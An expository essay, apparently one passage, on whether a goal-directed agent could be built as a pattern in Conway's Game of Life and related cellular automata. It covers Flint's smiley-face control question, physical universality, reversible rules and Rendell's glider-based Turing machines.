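# Building an AI agent as a pattern in a cellular automaton, and what it shows about embedded agency

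## The question and the world in which it is asked

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all change together by one rule that looks only at nearby cells. John von Neumann devised the first one around 1950, while he was looking for a system that could copy itself, and gave each cell 29 possible states. The best-known automaton, Conway's Game of Life, or just Life, is far simpler. The mathematician John Conway introduced it in 1970. It has two states and a rule that fits in a sentence, yet people have built working computers inside it. Could they also build an arrangement of cells that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them, acts towards a goal and copies itself? A cellular automaton suits this question because its world has no hidden parts. Anyone can write down its physics in full, and any agent in it has to be a pattern of cells.

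### Life and its objects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* specifies an automaton by four choices: the shape of the grid, the list of possible cell states, each cell's neighbourhood, and the rule that determines a cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood. One update of the whole grid is a generation. The rule is the fixed physics of the world. A pattern is an arrangement of cell states that evolves under the rule, and a builder can choose the pattern but not the rule.

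Life runs on a flat grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's neighbours are the eight cells that touch it, diagonals included. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Every other cell is off in the next generation.

A row of four on cells, the first example in Johnston and Greene's textbook *Conway's Game of Life*, is small enough to follow by hand:

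```
Generation 0     Generation 1     Generation 2
 . . . .          . O O .          . O O .
 O O O O          . O O .          O . . O
 . . . .          . O O .          . O O .
```

In the starting row, each end cell has one neighbour that is on, so it dies. The two middle cells have two each and survive. The off cells directly above and below the middle cells each touch three on cells, so they turn on. The pattern is now a block two cells wide and three high. Its four corner cells have three on neighbours each and survive, while the two cells in the middle row have five each and die. The off cells to the left and right of the middle row each touch three on cells and turn on. The result is a ring of six cells that no longer changes, because each has exactly two on neighbours and no off cell has exactly three.

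Life enthusiasts call a pattern that doesn't change from one generation to the next a still life. This one is the beehive. The simplest still life is the block, a two-by-two square. Other patterns change but repeat, such as the blinker, a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical forever.

The glider has five cells, and after four generations the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. Richard Guy spotted the first one in 1969 while watching the debris of another pattern for Conway, according to the entry *Glider* in LifeWiki, an encyclopedia maintained by Life enthusiasts. The shape advances because cells switch on at its front and off at its back; no cell moves, and the rule contains nothing about motion. A glider can carry a signal across empty space, and two gliders that collide can leave something behind. The table of two-glider collisions in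 the *Life Lexicon*, a glossary of the field, covers 71 different cases. Both gliders vanish in 28 of them, while six leave a block and another six leave a mess.

A gun is a stationary pattern that emits gliders, or other moving patterns, without end. Bill Gosper found the first in November 1970. It has 36 cells, fires once every 30 generations, and was the first known finite pattern to grow without limit, according to LifeWiki's entry *Gosper glider gun*. An eater is a small still life that absorbs a glider and survives. The most common eater recovers its shape four generations after the hit (LifeWiki, *Eater 1/Snippet*). Eaters are about as tough as patterns in Life get, but they are not very tough. A contributor to the forum thread *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* went further and wrote that Life has no known robust structures at all, since even an eater survives only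 gliders from particular directions.

A region filled at random stays active for a while and then settles into ash, a disordered scatter of blocks, blinkers, beehives and similar debris. LifeWiki's entry *Soup* reports experiments in which starting densities anywhere from 25 to 50 percent led to roughly the same final density, about 2.87 percent, or one on cell in 35. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, simulated square grids of different sizes and found that the characteristic settling time grows as the width to the power 1.66, so a grid ten times as wide needs about 46 times as many generations to settle.

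Anything that acts in this world has to be an embedded agent, meaning that it is made of the same stuff as its world, it is smaller than that world, and the world can change it. A chess program, by contrast, receives positions through one channel and sends moves through another, and no move on the board can alter its memory. A machine in Life has such channels only if someone builds them out of cells, and those cells obey the same rule as all the others. A stray glider can wreck the machine's sensor, its memory or the part that chooses its actions. The machine also cannot store a complete cell-by-cell copy of the grid, because it is only a small part of that grid.

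### The control question

Alex Flint gives the most exact version of the problem in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong. A designer chooses the state of every cell in the top-left 10^20 by 10^20 corner of a Life grid with 10^30 rows and 10^30 columns. Coin flips set all the other cells, and the designer must choose without seeing the results. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10^60 generations. The control question is whether any choice for the corner achieves this.

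The corner holds 10^40 of the grid's 10^60 cells, or one part in 10^20. A glider takes four generations to advance one cell, so it could cross an empty grid in about 4 × 10^30 generations, a tiny fraction of the 10^60 allowed. But a machine that dealt with the cells one after another would have only one generation for each, so the work would have to go on in very many places at once. If Cornu and Hilhorst's power law held at this size, which is an enormous extrapolation from any grid that a computer can simulate, the random part would settle in about 10^50 generations. The machine would then spend nearly all of its time surrounded by ash.

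Flint picked Life because its physics is simple and because people are not used to seeing purposeful things in it. He thought one way to meet the challenge would be to build an AI in the corner, a pattern that gathers information with sensors, forms hypotheses and acts to produce the smiley face. He acknowledged that this is far beyond an ordinary computer in Life, which breaks if almost any one of its on cells switches off. The pseudonymous commenter gwern suggested a shortcut in which the machine would seal itself behind a wall of eaters and draw the face inside its own corner, using still lifes as pixels. Flint replied that the target covers the whole grid. He had in mind an AI that starts in a single room on Earth and eventually influences the arrangement of matter across the Milky Way.

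### Objections and amendments

The question as first worded had an easy negative answer, which Richard Kennaway gave in a comment. For any proposed corner pattern, one can place a copy rotated by 180 degrees in the opposite corner and leave every other cell off. The grid then looks the same upside down. Life's rule is the same in all directions, so the grid keeps this symmetry for ever and can never become a smiley face, which lacks it. Every pattern therefore fails in at least one surrounding.

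Kennaway's surrounding is very unusual, but Charlie Steiner pointed to a whole family of bad ones. The random part could contain another machine, just as capable, that is trying to make a frowning face, and the two machines cannot both succeed.

Oscar Cunningham replied that success with high probability was surely all that anyone wanted, and that hardly any random surroundings contain an enemy. He gave his reasoning in another comment on Flint's post. A given pattern of n cells has a chance of 1 in 2^n of appearing at any one position. A random grid of A cells has about A positions, so it should contain about A/2^n copies, and one can expect to find the pattern only if n is below log2(A). For 10^60 cells the limit is 199 cells, or a box of 14 by 14. (Cunningham took the grid to have 10^120 cells and got 20 by 20, which doesn't affect the argument.) Gosper's gun occupies a box of 36 by 9,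 which is 324 cells, so the coin flips are very unlikely to produce even one at the start. Flint used the same estimate in reverse: if an intelligent machine fitted into a billion cells, a random grid would need about 2^(10^9) cells before one was likely to appear. Conway, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it probable that intelligent, self-reproducing animals would emerge in a random Life space if it were large enough, but 10^60 cells looks far too small. The estimate covers only patterns present at the start, though, and something could in principle grow from a smaller seed.

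Two further objections concern the target. Some states of the grid, called Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor, so they can occur only at generation 0. A theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill, explained in LifeWiki's entry *Garden of Eden*, establishes that an automaton has such states exactly when two different finite patterns turn into the same pattern in one step. In Life, an empty grid and a grid with a single on cell both become empty, so Life had to contain Gardens of Eden, and Roger Banks and colleagues at MIT constructed one in 1971. Even a small patch can make a state unreachable. An orphan is a finite patch that no earlier generation can produce, whatever lies around it, and the smallest known orphan, which Steven Eker found in 2017, specifies only 88 cells. By Cunningham's count, a picture of 10^60 cells drawn by coin flips would contain some 10^33 copies of it, so almost every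 picture one might demand, cell for cell, cannot be reached from any starting state.

The other objection is that nearly all final states of the grid are out of reach, whatever machine the designer puts in the corner. There are 2^(10^40) ways to set the corner and 2^(10^60) possible states of the whole grid. Once the surroundings are fixed, each setting of the corner leads to exactly one final state, so the designer can reach at most 2^(10^40) of them.

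Flint's amended question asks for a final state that is close to a simple target, in most random surroundings. Because the machine has to succeed only in most surroundings, the rotated duplicate no longer matters, and neither do the rival machines if Cunningham's estimate is right. Gardens of Eden are no longer a problem either, because the result may differ in some cells from a picture that no generation can produce exactly. The target has to be simple because, even if a tenth of the cells were allowed to be wrong, 2^(10^40) outcomes would come near only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible pictures. Flint expresses simplicity as low Kolmogorov complexity, which means that a short computer program can print the picture. A smiley face qualifies, unlike a photograph of random noise, and its description fits easily into the corner with room left for the machine.

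The post gives two figures for how many surroundings count as most. The main text, which Flint updated after comments came in, requires success in at least 99 percent of them, while the appendix requires at least 1 percent. Either figure is enough to answer the objections, and the gap may matter less in practice than it seems. The machine would have to get past ash containing something like 10^58 on cells. If it cannot repair the damage from a bad encounter, it will almost certainly meet one that destroys it. If it can, it will probably get through nearly everywhere. A success rate in between would be plausible mainly if the outcome depended on the first few encounters, before the machine had established itself. Flint does not insist on the other numbers either. Engineering in Life takes a lot of room, and he would scale everything up if 10^20 by 10^20 cells turned out to be too few.

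### Three standards of success

A machine could fall well short of the smiley face and still be remarkable, so it matters which standard we apply. The least demanding is *running*, which requires only that the cells compute an agent's program. A machine that meets this standard is like the chess program, except that it runs on unusual hardware. The builder writes any inputs into the starting pattern, keeps the surroundings empty, and reads the answer at the end.

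*Interacting* also requires the machine to pick up information about cells outside itself and change some of those cells in response. Flint imagined that it might throw out a fairly large structure, which would hit whatever was there and send back gliders that depended on what it hit. Such a probe alters the thing it measures, and the returning gliders have to hit something that can survive them. Mitchell Porter made much the same distinction in a comment, saying that stable circuits are enough to have an AI, but an AI that shapes its surroundings needs a physics that permits observation and manipulation.

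*Controlling* means that the machine decides the state of a region far larger than itself, as the control question requires. This is the hardest of the three, but a machine need not run an agent's program to do it. Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought that an unintelligent replicator might manage it. In his design, a moving wall would sweep the grid nearly clean, and crude self-copying machines behind it would keep track of their position and switch on or off to form the face. Flint's AI hypothesis is that no machine this unintelligent could succeed.

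## Choosing the rule: what the world's physics must allow

The builder of a machine in a cellular automaton chooses the rule before the grid starts running and cannot change it afterward. One obvious requirement is computational universality, meaning that patterns can perform any computation an ordinary computer can. Life and many other simple automata meet this requirement. Universality is enough for a machine that only has to run an agent's program. But to interact with its surroundings and control them, a machine must also be able to detect and change the contents of the cells around it, and a rule can be universal without allowing this.

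In a blog post titled *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives two examples of rules that make a task impossible. The task is for a machine to reverse every cell in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, turning on cells off and off cells on. If the rule allows walls that no signal can cross, the square could contain a hollow box with such walls. A machine outside can't detect whether a particle is bouncing around in the box, so it can't do the job. Life fails for another reason. A single on cell deep inside the square, surrounded by off cells, disappears in the next generation, and no trace of it ever reaches the machine.

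Aaronson calls this the "egghead" problem. A universe might be full of beings that can search for counterexamples to a conjecture about prime numbers but cannot build a shelter against incoming on cells, or even detect them.

### Physical universality

Dominik Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, put the missing requirement into exact form. Take any finite region R and any one-to-one transformation π of the region's possible contents. A rule is physically universal if there is always some setting e of the cells outside R, and some number of generations t, such that a region which starts with contents c ends with contents π(c), whatever c was:

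α_t(e, c)|_R = π(c) for every c

Here α_t(e, c) is the whole grid after t generations, and the bar with R restricts it to the region. The setting e is the machine, which its builder has to fix before knowing c, so the same machine must work whatever the region contains.

Janzing considered two weaker definitions and found both unsatisfactory. The first lets the builder design the machine for contents of the region that are already known. But someone must have read the region to know them, and reading is a physical process that the rule itself ought to support. The second requires only that a machine can put any chosen pattern into R, regardless of what was there. A rule that shifts the whole grid by one cell per generation passes this test, because the builder can place the pattern upstream and wait for it to arrive, even though nothing in such a world ever interacts with anything else. The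 full definition excludes the shift. It also covers measurement, because the builder can put an instrument inside the region and choose a transformation that changes the instrument according to what lies next to it. Since the machine consists of ordinary cells, a larger machine could do the same to it, so the line between controller and controlled system can be moved.

Janzing left open whether any rule satisfies the definition. Luke Schaeffer found one in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2014), after working out why the familiar candidates fail. A physically universal rule has to be reversible, so that every state of the grid has exactly one predecessor. Life is irreversible. The number of patterns that turn into empty space in a single generation grows exponentially with the size of the region, and the differences between them are gone by the time a signal from outside arrives.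 Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton that can compute anything, fails for the same reason. Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton, which computes with colliding particles, is reversible but fails because it allows Aaronson's walls, which hide whatever is behind them and which nothing can move or destroy.

### How Schaeffer's automaton works

Each cell in Schaeffer's automaton is either on or off. The rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks, and every block updates independently in each generation. The division then shifts diagonally by one cell, so that each new block contains one cell from each of four old blocks, and it shifts back in the following generation. If exactly three cells in a block are on, the block stays as it is. Otherwise, each cell swaps states with the one in the opposite corner.

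```
One particle         Three particles
 O .      . .         O O      O O
 . .  ->  . O         O .  ->  O .
```

Cells that are on behave like particles, and their number never changes. A lone particle jumps to the opposite corner of its block. After the division into blocks shifts, it is back in its starting corner, now of a new block, and jumps again, so it keeps travelling diagonally at one cell per generation. Two particles that meet do not affect each other. When three meet, two are head-on and the third comes in at right angles, and all the machinery depends on this one kind of collision. In the right-hand diagram, the head-on pair at the top right and bottom left pass as usual, while the particle at the top left reverses direction.

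It also makes any region readable. Schaeffer proved a diffusion theorem: if all the particles on the grid start inside a square 2n cells wide, then after 2n generations the square is empty and the particles are flying away in four groups, one along each diagonal. A machine therefore doesn't need to probe the square, because the contents come out by themselves, encoded as the presence or absence of a particle in each of 4n² predictable places.

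The machine consists of many more particles, placed so that each arrives where and when it is needed. Some intercept the four groups and redirect their signals into a single column moving northeast. To turn a signal through a right angle, the builder sends one particle at it head-on and another from the side. The side particle turns back if the signal is a particle and carries on if it is a gap, so it takes away a copy of the signal.

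The column then serves as a computer's memory. Schaeffer builds a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0, because NOR gates alone are enough for any circuit. A test particle travels along the column. At each input signal it meets a helper particle and turns back if the signal is 1. If it passes all the inputs, it helps knock a new particle into the column, which stands for an output of 1; otherwise that place stays empty. A circuit of these gates first works backwards from the escaped particles to what the square contained. It then applies the desired transformation and works backwards from the result to the four groups of particles that would produce it by converging on the square. More particles steer the output signals into those four groups and send them in.

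The number of generations grows only polynomially with the width of the square and the number of gates, but the constants are large. Schaeffer estimated about 50,000 generations for a ten-by-ten square, even if the transformation takes very few gates. According to Aaronson, Schaeffer also ran the construction in Golly, a program for simulating cellular automata.

*A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) does the same on a line of cells. Each cell can hold up to four particles, one slow and one fast in each direction, which gives 16 states. Slow particles move one cell per generation and fast ones move two. When a cell contains both fast particles, any slow particle in it reverses direction, and when it contains both slow particles, any fast particle in it reverses. A signal on a line cannot go round an obstacle, so the builder has to steer it by timing,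 because a particle that slows down earlier ends up somewhere else. Salo and Törmä proved that with enough time a few auxiliary particles can always shift a signal to the required path without unwanted collisions. The rest follows Schaeffer's plan and also needs a diffusion theorem. They left open whether a line of two-state cells could be physically universal.

### The machine on the outside

These constructions solve the egghead problem but don't answer the control question. In Janzing's definition, the builder sets every cell outside a finite region, and the machine can be enormously larger than the thing it works on. But Flint's designer sets only one small corner and has to influence all the other cells, which are set by coin flips. Schaeffer's particles must cross a lot of space without hitting anything unintended. When a reader asked about noise, Aaronson replied that the construction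 is extremely sensitive to even the smallest amount.

The diffusion theorem also means that a machine 1,000 cells across, in otherwise empty space, flies apart within about 1,000 generations. It can evaluate a circuit of fixed size, but as Aaronson points out, no finite number of particles can keep a computation going indefinitely. No pattern in this world could therefore hold together long enough to be an agent with a body, a memory and a history.

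Other physically universal rules might allow longer-lived machines, but Janzing proved that none allows a machine to guarantee that its result will last forever. Suppose a finite device could keep a region in a chosen state, such as a finished smiley face, from generation t onwards, whatever the rest of the grid contained. Physical universality implies that some arrangement of the other cells would swap the contents of the region and its device with those of an equally large area more than t cells away. Signals travel at most one cell per generation, so the swap finishes after generation t. At that point the region contains whatever the distant area contained at the start, which need not be the chosen state, so the guarantee fails.

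### Reversibility, conservation and the control question

The essay *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* recommends reversible rules for a different reason: the laws of our universe appear to be reversible, at least to an extremely good approximation. When two moving patterns collide in a reversible world, something has to come out, because otherwise the information about what went in would be lost. In Life, by contrast, objects often vanish, and most collisions wreck both objects.

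One of the rules it lists is Critters, which Margolus devised with Tommaso Toffoli in the 1980s. Critters uses the same shifting two-by-two blocks as Schaeffer's rule. A block with two on cells stays as it is. In every other block all four cells flip, and a block that had three on cells also turns through 180 degrees. No two blocks ever become the same block, so the rule is reversible. The number of on cells before each generation equals the number of off cells after it, and over any two generations the number of on cells is therefore conserved. A lone on cell, which would die at once in Life, hops one cell diagonally and hops back, and repeats this every four generations. (In odd generations the picture is a negative, with one off cell in a field of on cells.)

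Conservation makes patterns harder to destroy but also harder to make. Oscar Cunningham noted in the comments on Flint's post that a self-replicator in Critters would need food, meaning a supply of on cells for its copies.

In the same thread, Paul Christiano concluded that the control task must be impossible on average under a reversible rule, and that a machine can succeed only if it is allowed to assume something about its surroundings, such as that they are sparse. He gave no figures, and the short calculations below do not come from a published source.

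Take Flint's grid of 10^60 two-state cells, join its opposite edges so that a reversible rule works everywhere, and fix the 10^40 cells of the corner. The other cells can start in 2^(10^60 − 10^40) ways. A reversible rule never merges two states, so these starts lead to exactly as many different final grids. Now count the grids that resemble the target. If a fraction d of the cells may be wrong, there are at most 2^(H(d) × 10^60) of them, where

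H(d) = −d log2(d) − (1 − d) log2(1 − d)

H(d) is 0 when d is 0 and reaches 1 only when d is one half. For 99 percent of the final grids to count as near the target, H(d) must be at least about 1 − 10^−20. Close to its peak, H(1/2 − x) is roughly 1 − 2.9x², so x can be no larger than about 6 × 10^−11. "Near" would therefore have to include grids with 49.99999999 percent of their cells wrong, while a grid filled by coin flips has 50 percent wrong on average. Flint's lower threshold, success in 1 percent of surroundings, leads to the same answer, because dividing the number of grids by 99 is equivalent to fixing the states of fewer than seven of the 10^60 cells.

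The same count limits how much of the picture the machine can get exactly right. A set of cells that must match the picture in 99 percent of surroundings can have at most 10^40 members, which is the size of the corner. The designer could have drawn that much of the picture in the corner at the start. Ben, another commenter on Flint's post, explained this in terms of fuel. To bring an unknown part of a reversible world into a known state, a machine has to scramble something that was known, which serves as its fuel. The machine may find more fuel outside, but it usually cannot also draw the picture on the cells it uses as fuel.

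A sparse start supplies such fuel under some rules. Suppose each outside cell has a 1 percent chance of being on. Almost all starts then belong to a set of about 2^(0.081 × 10^60) grids, since H(0.01) is 0.081. There are equally few final grids, so the count now requires only that we allow about 1 percent of the cells to be wrong. The machine could in principle move all the disorder into a region covering 8 percent of the grid and make the rest perfect. The number of states no longer rules out such a machine, but this doesn't show that one exists.

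Sparseness alone does not help in Critters. The rule conserves the number of on cells over every two generations, so a grid with 1 percent of its cells on can only become another such grid, and a random sprinkling is already as disordered as that number permits. Fixing the corner narrows the possible outcomes by a factor of at most 2^(10^40), but among all grids with 1 percent of their cells on, those with a large, recognisable face are far rarer than one in 2^(10^40). Sparseness alone does not help under Schaeffer's rule either, because it also conserves particles. The on cells would have to start out unevenly spread, with some areas crowded and others empty. Janzing proposed a starting state like this, half random and half blank, as a model of a universe with a hot part and a cold part, and observed that interesting structure could begin to grow only at the boundary between them.

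Life avoids this problem by merging states. LifeWiki's figure for the density of ash, 2.87 percent, gives H = 0.19, so a settled grid holds at most 0.19 bits per cell, compared with the one bit per cell supplied by the coin flips. At least four fifths of the disorder is gone before any machine acts. In a comment under Flint's post, Alex Altair replied to someone who expected something like the second law of thermodynamics to forbid a general method of clearing ash. He pointed out that entropy can fall everywhere at once in Life, and took this as a good reason to think that an ash-clearing machine is possible. This rules out one proof that the machine is impossible, but doesn't show how to build it.

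### What it costs to keep a cell under control

A machine that has cleared an area must also keep it clear. Janzing and Wocjan (2017), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, measured the resources needed for such work by counting the cells that someone has to set in advance, assuming all other cells are in an unknown state. The measure comes from Landauer's principle that putting one unknown bit into a known state takes a minimum amount of energy. A cell that must be empty counts as much as one that must be on.

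Their test case is a cell that switches on and off repeatedly. In Life, a blinker does this on its own until something hits it, and a collision can't be ruled out when the cells beyond a finite cleared border are unknown. Janzing and Wocjan add a third state to Life, a brick, which never changes and which neighbouring cells treat as off. A blinker inside a ring of bricks runs for ever, so the resources needed per flip fall towards zero. Margolus's billiard-ball rule, which is reversible, allows the same kind of protection, so reversibility does not rule it out.

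Schaeffer's automaton has no walls, and the obvious way to flip a cell n times is to aim a long line of alternating particles and gaps at it. Janzing and Wocjan proved that the width of any arrangement that does this must grow at least in proportion to n. If the whole arrangement fitted into a square narrower than the number of generations, then by the diffusion theorem the square would be empty by the end, whatever the cell had contained. Even preserving one cell's contents for Flint's 10^60 generations would take a prepared area at least 10^60 cells across, while his whole grid is 10^30 cells wide. Janzing and Wocjan could not show that every physically universal rule requires this much space, but they argued that control and stability conflict, since an outside world that can reach every cell can also disturb it.

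Gurkenglas, a commenter on Flint's post, thought that control in Life depends entirely on whether someone can build a wall that protects everything behind it. Such a wall would protect a machine, but the machine could not affect anything that was already behind another wall of this kind.

Peter Gács proved in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001) that information can survive without walls in a one-dimensional automaton, even when every cell has a small chance of error in each generation. No wall could be permanent under such noise, so the protection has to come from constant repair. The cells form blocks, and each block simulates a single cell of a second automaton while correcting errors among its members. The simulated cells form blocks that simulate a third automaton even more reliably, and so on. This hierarchy lets the automaton store information and compute with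 it indefinitely.

Gács's theorem shows that machines made of cells need not be as brittle as those in Life. But it assumes that errors are rare and that every cell takes part in the error-correction scheme from the start. Flint's machine starts next to an entirely random area whose cells take no part in such a scheme. Error correction also merges states, because many damaged versions of a block must become the same repaired block. Under a reversible rule, the machine would have to store the record of the damage elsewhere, which would require a steady supply of blank cells.

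### Life, a reversible rule or one made to order

Life suits the control question as Flint posed it better than its fragility suggests. It is not physically universal, but the proof depends on information that disappears before a machine can read it. A machine built to draw a face doesn't need most of that information, and its task is easier if the debris vanishes. Enthusiasts have also spent more than fifty years collecting guns, eaters and other parts. Because Conway did not design the rule around agents, little of an agent's success there would be due to physics tailored to help it.

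Someone who wants to draw conclusions about agents in our own universe has more reason to choose a reversible rule. The machine would then need fuel and somewhere to put its waste, as living things do, whereas in Life it needs neither. A reversible rule also raises a different control question, because the builder can no longer fill the surroundings by coin flips. The builder has to decide how much order to put there, and the result will depend on that decision.

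A purpose-built rule can provide whatever is missing. Bricks give shelter, Schaeffer's collisions give access to every cell, and von Neumann's 29 states made self-copying manageable. Researchers can also have a computer find a rule by training. But each of these conveniences makes the physics do some of what the pattern would otherwise have to do. With enough states, a rule could draw the smiley face from a single seed cell without the pattern doing anything that could be called acting towards a goal.

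## Running the agent's program on the grid

A machine in Life only has to compute an agent's program, with nothing around to disturb it, to meet the standard of running. People have built such computers since 2000, making the signals, logic and memory out of gliders and the patterns that gliders hit.

### A logic gate made of gliders

A Gosper gun fires one glider every 30 generations, which divides time into slots. A glider in a slot stands for 1 and an empty slot stands for 0, so a stream of gliders can carry any string of bits. In *Winning Ways* (1982), written with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy, Conway showed that collisions between such streams provide all the logic a computer needs. Rendell lists the parts in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (2014).

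The simplest gate is the NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A gun sends an unbroken stream of gliders across the input stream at a right angle, timed so that each input glider collides with one of the gun's gliders and both vanish. The gun's gliders survive only where the input has a gap, so the gun's stream carries the opposite of the input after the crossing.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Here the gun's stream crosses input A first and input B second, and the output is whatever remains of stream B:

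| A | B | What happens in the slot | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The gun's glider and A's glider vanish; B's glider flies on | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The gun's glider and A's glider vanish; B has no glider | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | The gun's glider passes A, meets B's glider, and both vanish | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | The gun's glider passes both crossings | 0 |

In the last case an eater has to absorb the leftover glider. If the builder uses that glider as the output instead, the same arrangement is a NOR gate, because the gun's glider survives only when both inputs are 0. As in Schaeffer's automaton, NOR gates alone are enough to build any circuit.

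Routing and timing the signals is harder than building the gates. Collisions use up the inputs, so the builder must copy any signal that two gates need. Both inputs must reach a gate in the same slot, so the builder must add a detour to the shorter path. Two streams can cross without collisions if each has a glider every 60 generations, but not if each has one every 30. In the mid-1980s David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built an adder that takes in two binary numbers as glider streams, lowest digit first, and emits their sum. In Rendell's example, it adds 14 and 3 in 900 generations.

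### Memory

Rendell's memory cell stores eight bits in a stream of gliders that travels round a loop. A pattern at its centre, which he calls a fanout, turns the stream into two copies. One copy goes round the loop and back into the fanout. The trip takes 240 generations, so the loop has places for eight gliders, one for each bit. The other copy heads for an exit, where a stream of gliders from a gun blocks it. To read the cell, the machine removes eight gliders from the blocking stream, and the stored bits leave through the gap.

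A stationary object can also serve as memory. In Dean Hickerson's sliding block memory of 1990, a block's distance from its starting point represents a number. Three gliders push the block one cell further along a diagonal, and two gliders pull it one cell back. One block can therefore store a number of any size if there is enough empty space. Paul Chapman used twelve such counters in a computer he built in 2002. It encoded data as powers of prime numbers, which made it very slow. It took 32.5 million generations to calculate 1 + 1.

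### Rendell's Turing machines

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads them one at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a fixed table specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter next and which way to move the head. With a suitable table and enough tape and time, the machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

Rendell built a Turing machine in Life in 2000. Its table is a three-by-three array of memory cells, with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. At every step, circuits along the edges compare the current state with each row's number and the current symbol with each column's. The matching row and column each send out a spaceship, a moving pattern somewhat larger than a glider. The two spaceships collide next to the memory cell where the row and column meet, and the collision opens the cell's exit. Eight bits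 then come out: one for the direction, three for the symbol to write and four for the next state.

The head stays still while the tape moves past it. The tape consists of two stacks, one on each side of the head. In each stack, streams of gliders act as walls that trap other gliders between them. To move the tape, the machine pushes a symbol onto one stack and takes a symbol off the other.

The whole machine occupies 1,700 by 1,600 cells, has 36,500 live cells at the start and takes 11,040 generations per step. Rendell gave it a program that doubles a row of 1s. Starting with two 1s, it produced four in 15 steps, or 165,600 generations.

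A universal Turing machine reads the description of another Turing machine from its tape and imitates it, so a new program doesn't require a new machine. The one Rendell completed in 2010 has 13 states and eight symbols, as he explains in *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*. It covers 12,690 by 12,652 cells and takes 18,960 generations per step. To imitate 29 steps of a doubling machine, it needed 6,113 steps of its own, or about 116 million generations. Its tape was still finite, so in 2011 Rendell added convoys of moving patterns that build blank tape faster than the machine can use it. (The dates come from LifeWiki's entry *Paul Rendell*.)

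### A cell made of cells

Brice Due's OTCA metapixel, completed in 2006, is a large Life pattern that behaves like one cell of Life, and a grid of metapixels behaves like a grid of Life cells. According to LifeWiki's entry *OTCA metapixel*, each metapixel occupies 2,048 by 2,048 cells, starts with 64,691 of them on, and takes 35,328 generations to simulate one generation.

Amanda Ghassaei worked out the mechanism by watching the pattern run and described it on her blog. In each cycle, nine spaceships travel around the metapixel, past its eight neighbours. Each neighbour that is on puts a small still life in their path, which destroys one ship. The surviving ships then collide with one coming the other way. The collision point depends on how many are left, and it directs two gliders to matching slots in two columns, one for switching on and one for staying on. An eater in a slot marks a number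 of neighbours that meets that column's condition. For Life, the first column has an eater in slot 3 and the second has eaters in slots 2 and 3. Putting the eaters in other slots gives a different automaton.

The metapixel stores the results as boats, which are five-cell still lifes. A boat deflects a passing glider by 90 degrees and disappears; if there is no boat, the glider flies straight on. A chain of these tests determines whether the metapixel switches. Hackaday's *Building a Working Game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life* (2017) reports that a group of hobbyists used metapixels to build Tetris, with all seven shapes moving, rotating and dropping correctly.

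### How large a program fits into the corner

Flint's designer has a corner of 10^40 cells and 10^60 generations. The following is a rough calculation from Rendell's dimensions, and it rests on four assumptions:

- A gate takes up a million cells, including its guns, wires and delays. Rendell's memory cells repeat every 134 cells in both directions, so each needs only about 18,000.
- Most connections between gates are short. If most were long, the wires would need far more room than the gates.
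- Signals travel as gliders, at four generations per cell.
- The surroundings are empty and nothing ever goes wrong.

The corner then has room for 10^34 gates. At the density of Rendell's memory cells it would have room for 5.6 × 10^35.

Suppose the program needs 10^20 gates, including memory, which is about a billion times the number of transistors on a large processor chip. Suppose also that each gate operates once per decision, and that the longest chain of gates that must operate one after another contains a million gates. The machine would cover a square 10^13 cells wide, which is 10^26 cells, or one part in 10^14 of the corner. A glider signal would take about 4 × 10^13 generations to cross it. Even if the signal had to travel that far at every step in the chain, a decision would take only 4 × 10^19 generations, and the machine could make 2.5 × 10^40 decisions in the time allowed.

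Rendell's universal machine is much less efficient because it does one thing at a time, but at 18,960 generations per step it would still complete about 5 × 10^55 steps. A longer tape does not slow it down, because symbols shift along the stacks in a wave and the next step can begin before the wave reaches the end. In Rendell's later design, each symbol takes up 90 cells along a diagonal, so the corner's diagonal has room for about 10^18 symbols. The corner therefore has enough space and time for a very capable program.

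### What a running program leaves out

Life is universal, so if some computer program is an agent, Life can run it. But universality doesn't establish whether any program is an agent. Someone who thinks an agent must be able to act on the world around it could accept everything about Rendell's machines and still deny that they could ever be agents.

The program may also have no contact with the cells around it. A Turing machine reads and writes only its tape. A builder could write an agent and a simulated world onto the tape, and the agent could run there without ever detecting or changing anything on the grid outside the machine. Similarly, an agent made of metapixels could sense and act in the world the metapixels form, but it could not detect a glider on the real grid until the glider had damaged one of them.

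Such damage is easy to do. Flint says these computers break if almost any on cell switches off, and the way a gun works helps explain why. A Gosper gun contains two copies of a pattern called the queen bee, which moves back and forth and leaves a beehive behind each time it turns. If the beehive is still there when the queen bee returns, the queen bee dies, so something has to clear the beehive away before then. When a gun dies, the NOT gates that depend on it output only 0s, and the AND gates that depend on it let input B through whatever input A is.

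Most off cells are less critical. Only 1.3 percent of the cells in Rendell's first machine are on, and a stray on cell in the middle of an empty stretch disappears in the next generation. The dangerous changes are those in or right next to the working parts. Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. In Life, a vote would correct a missing glider, but it wouldn't remove the debris of a collision, which can spread and destroy the other copies and the circuit that counts the votes.

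### Would a random grid contain an AI anyway?

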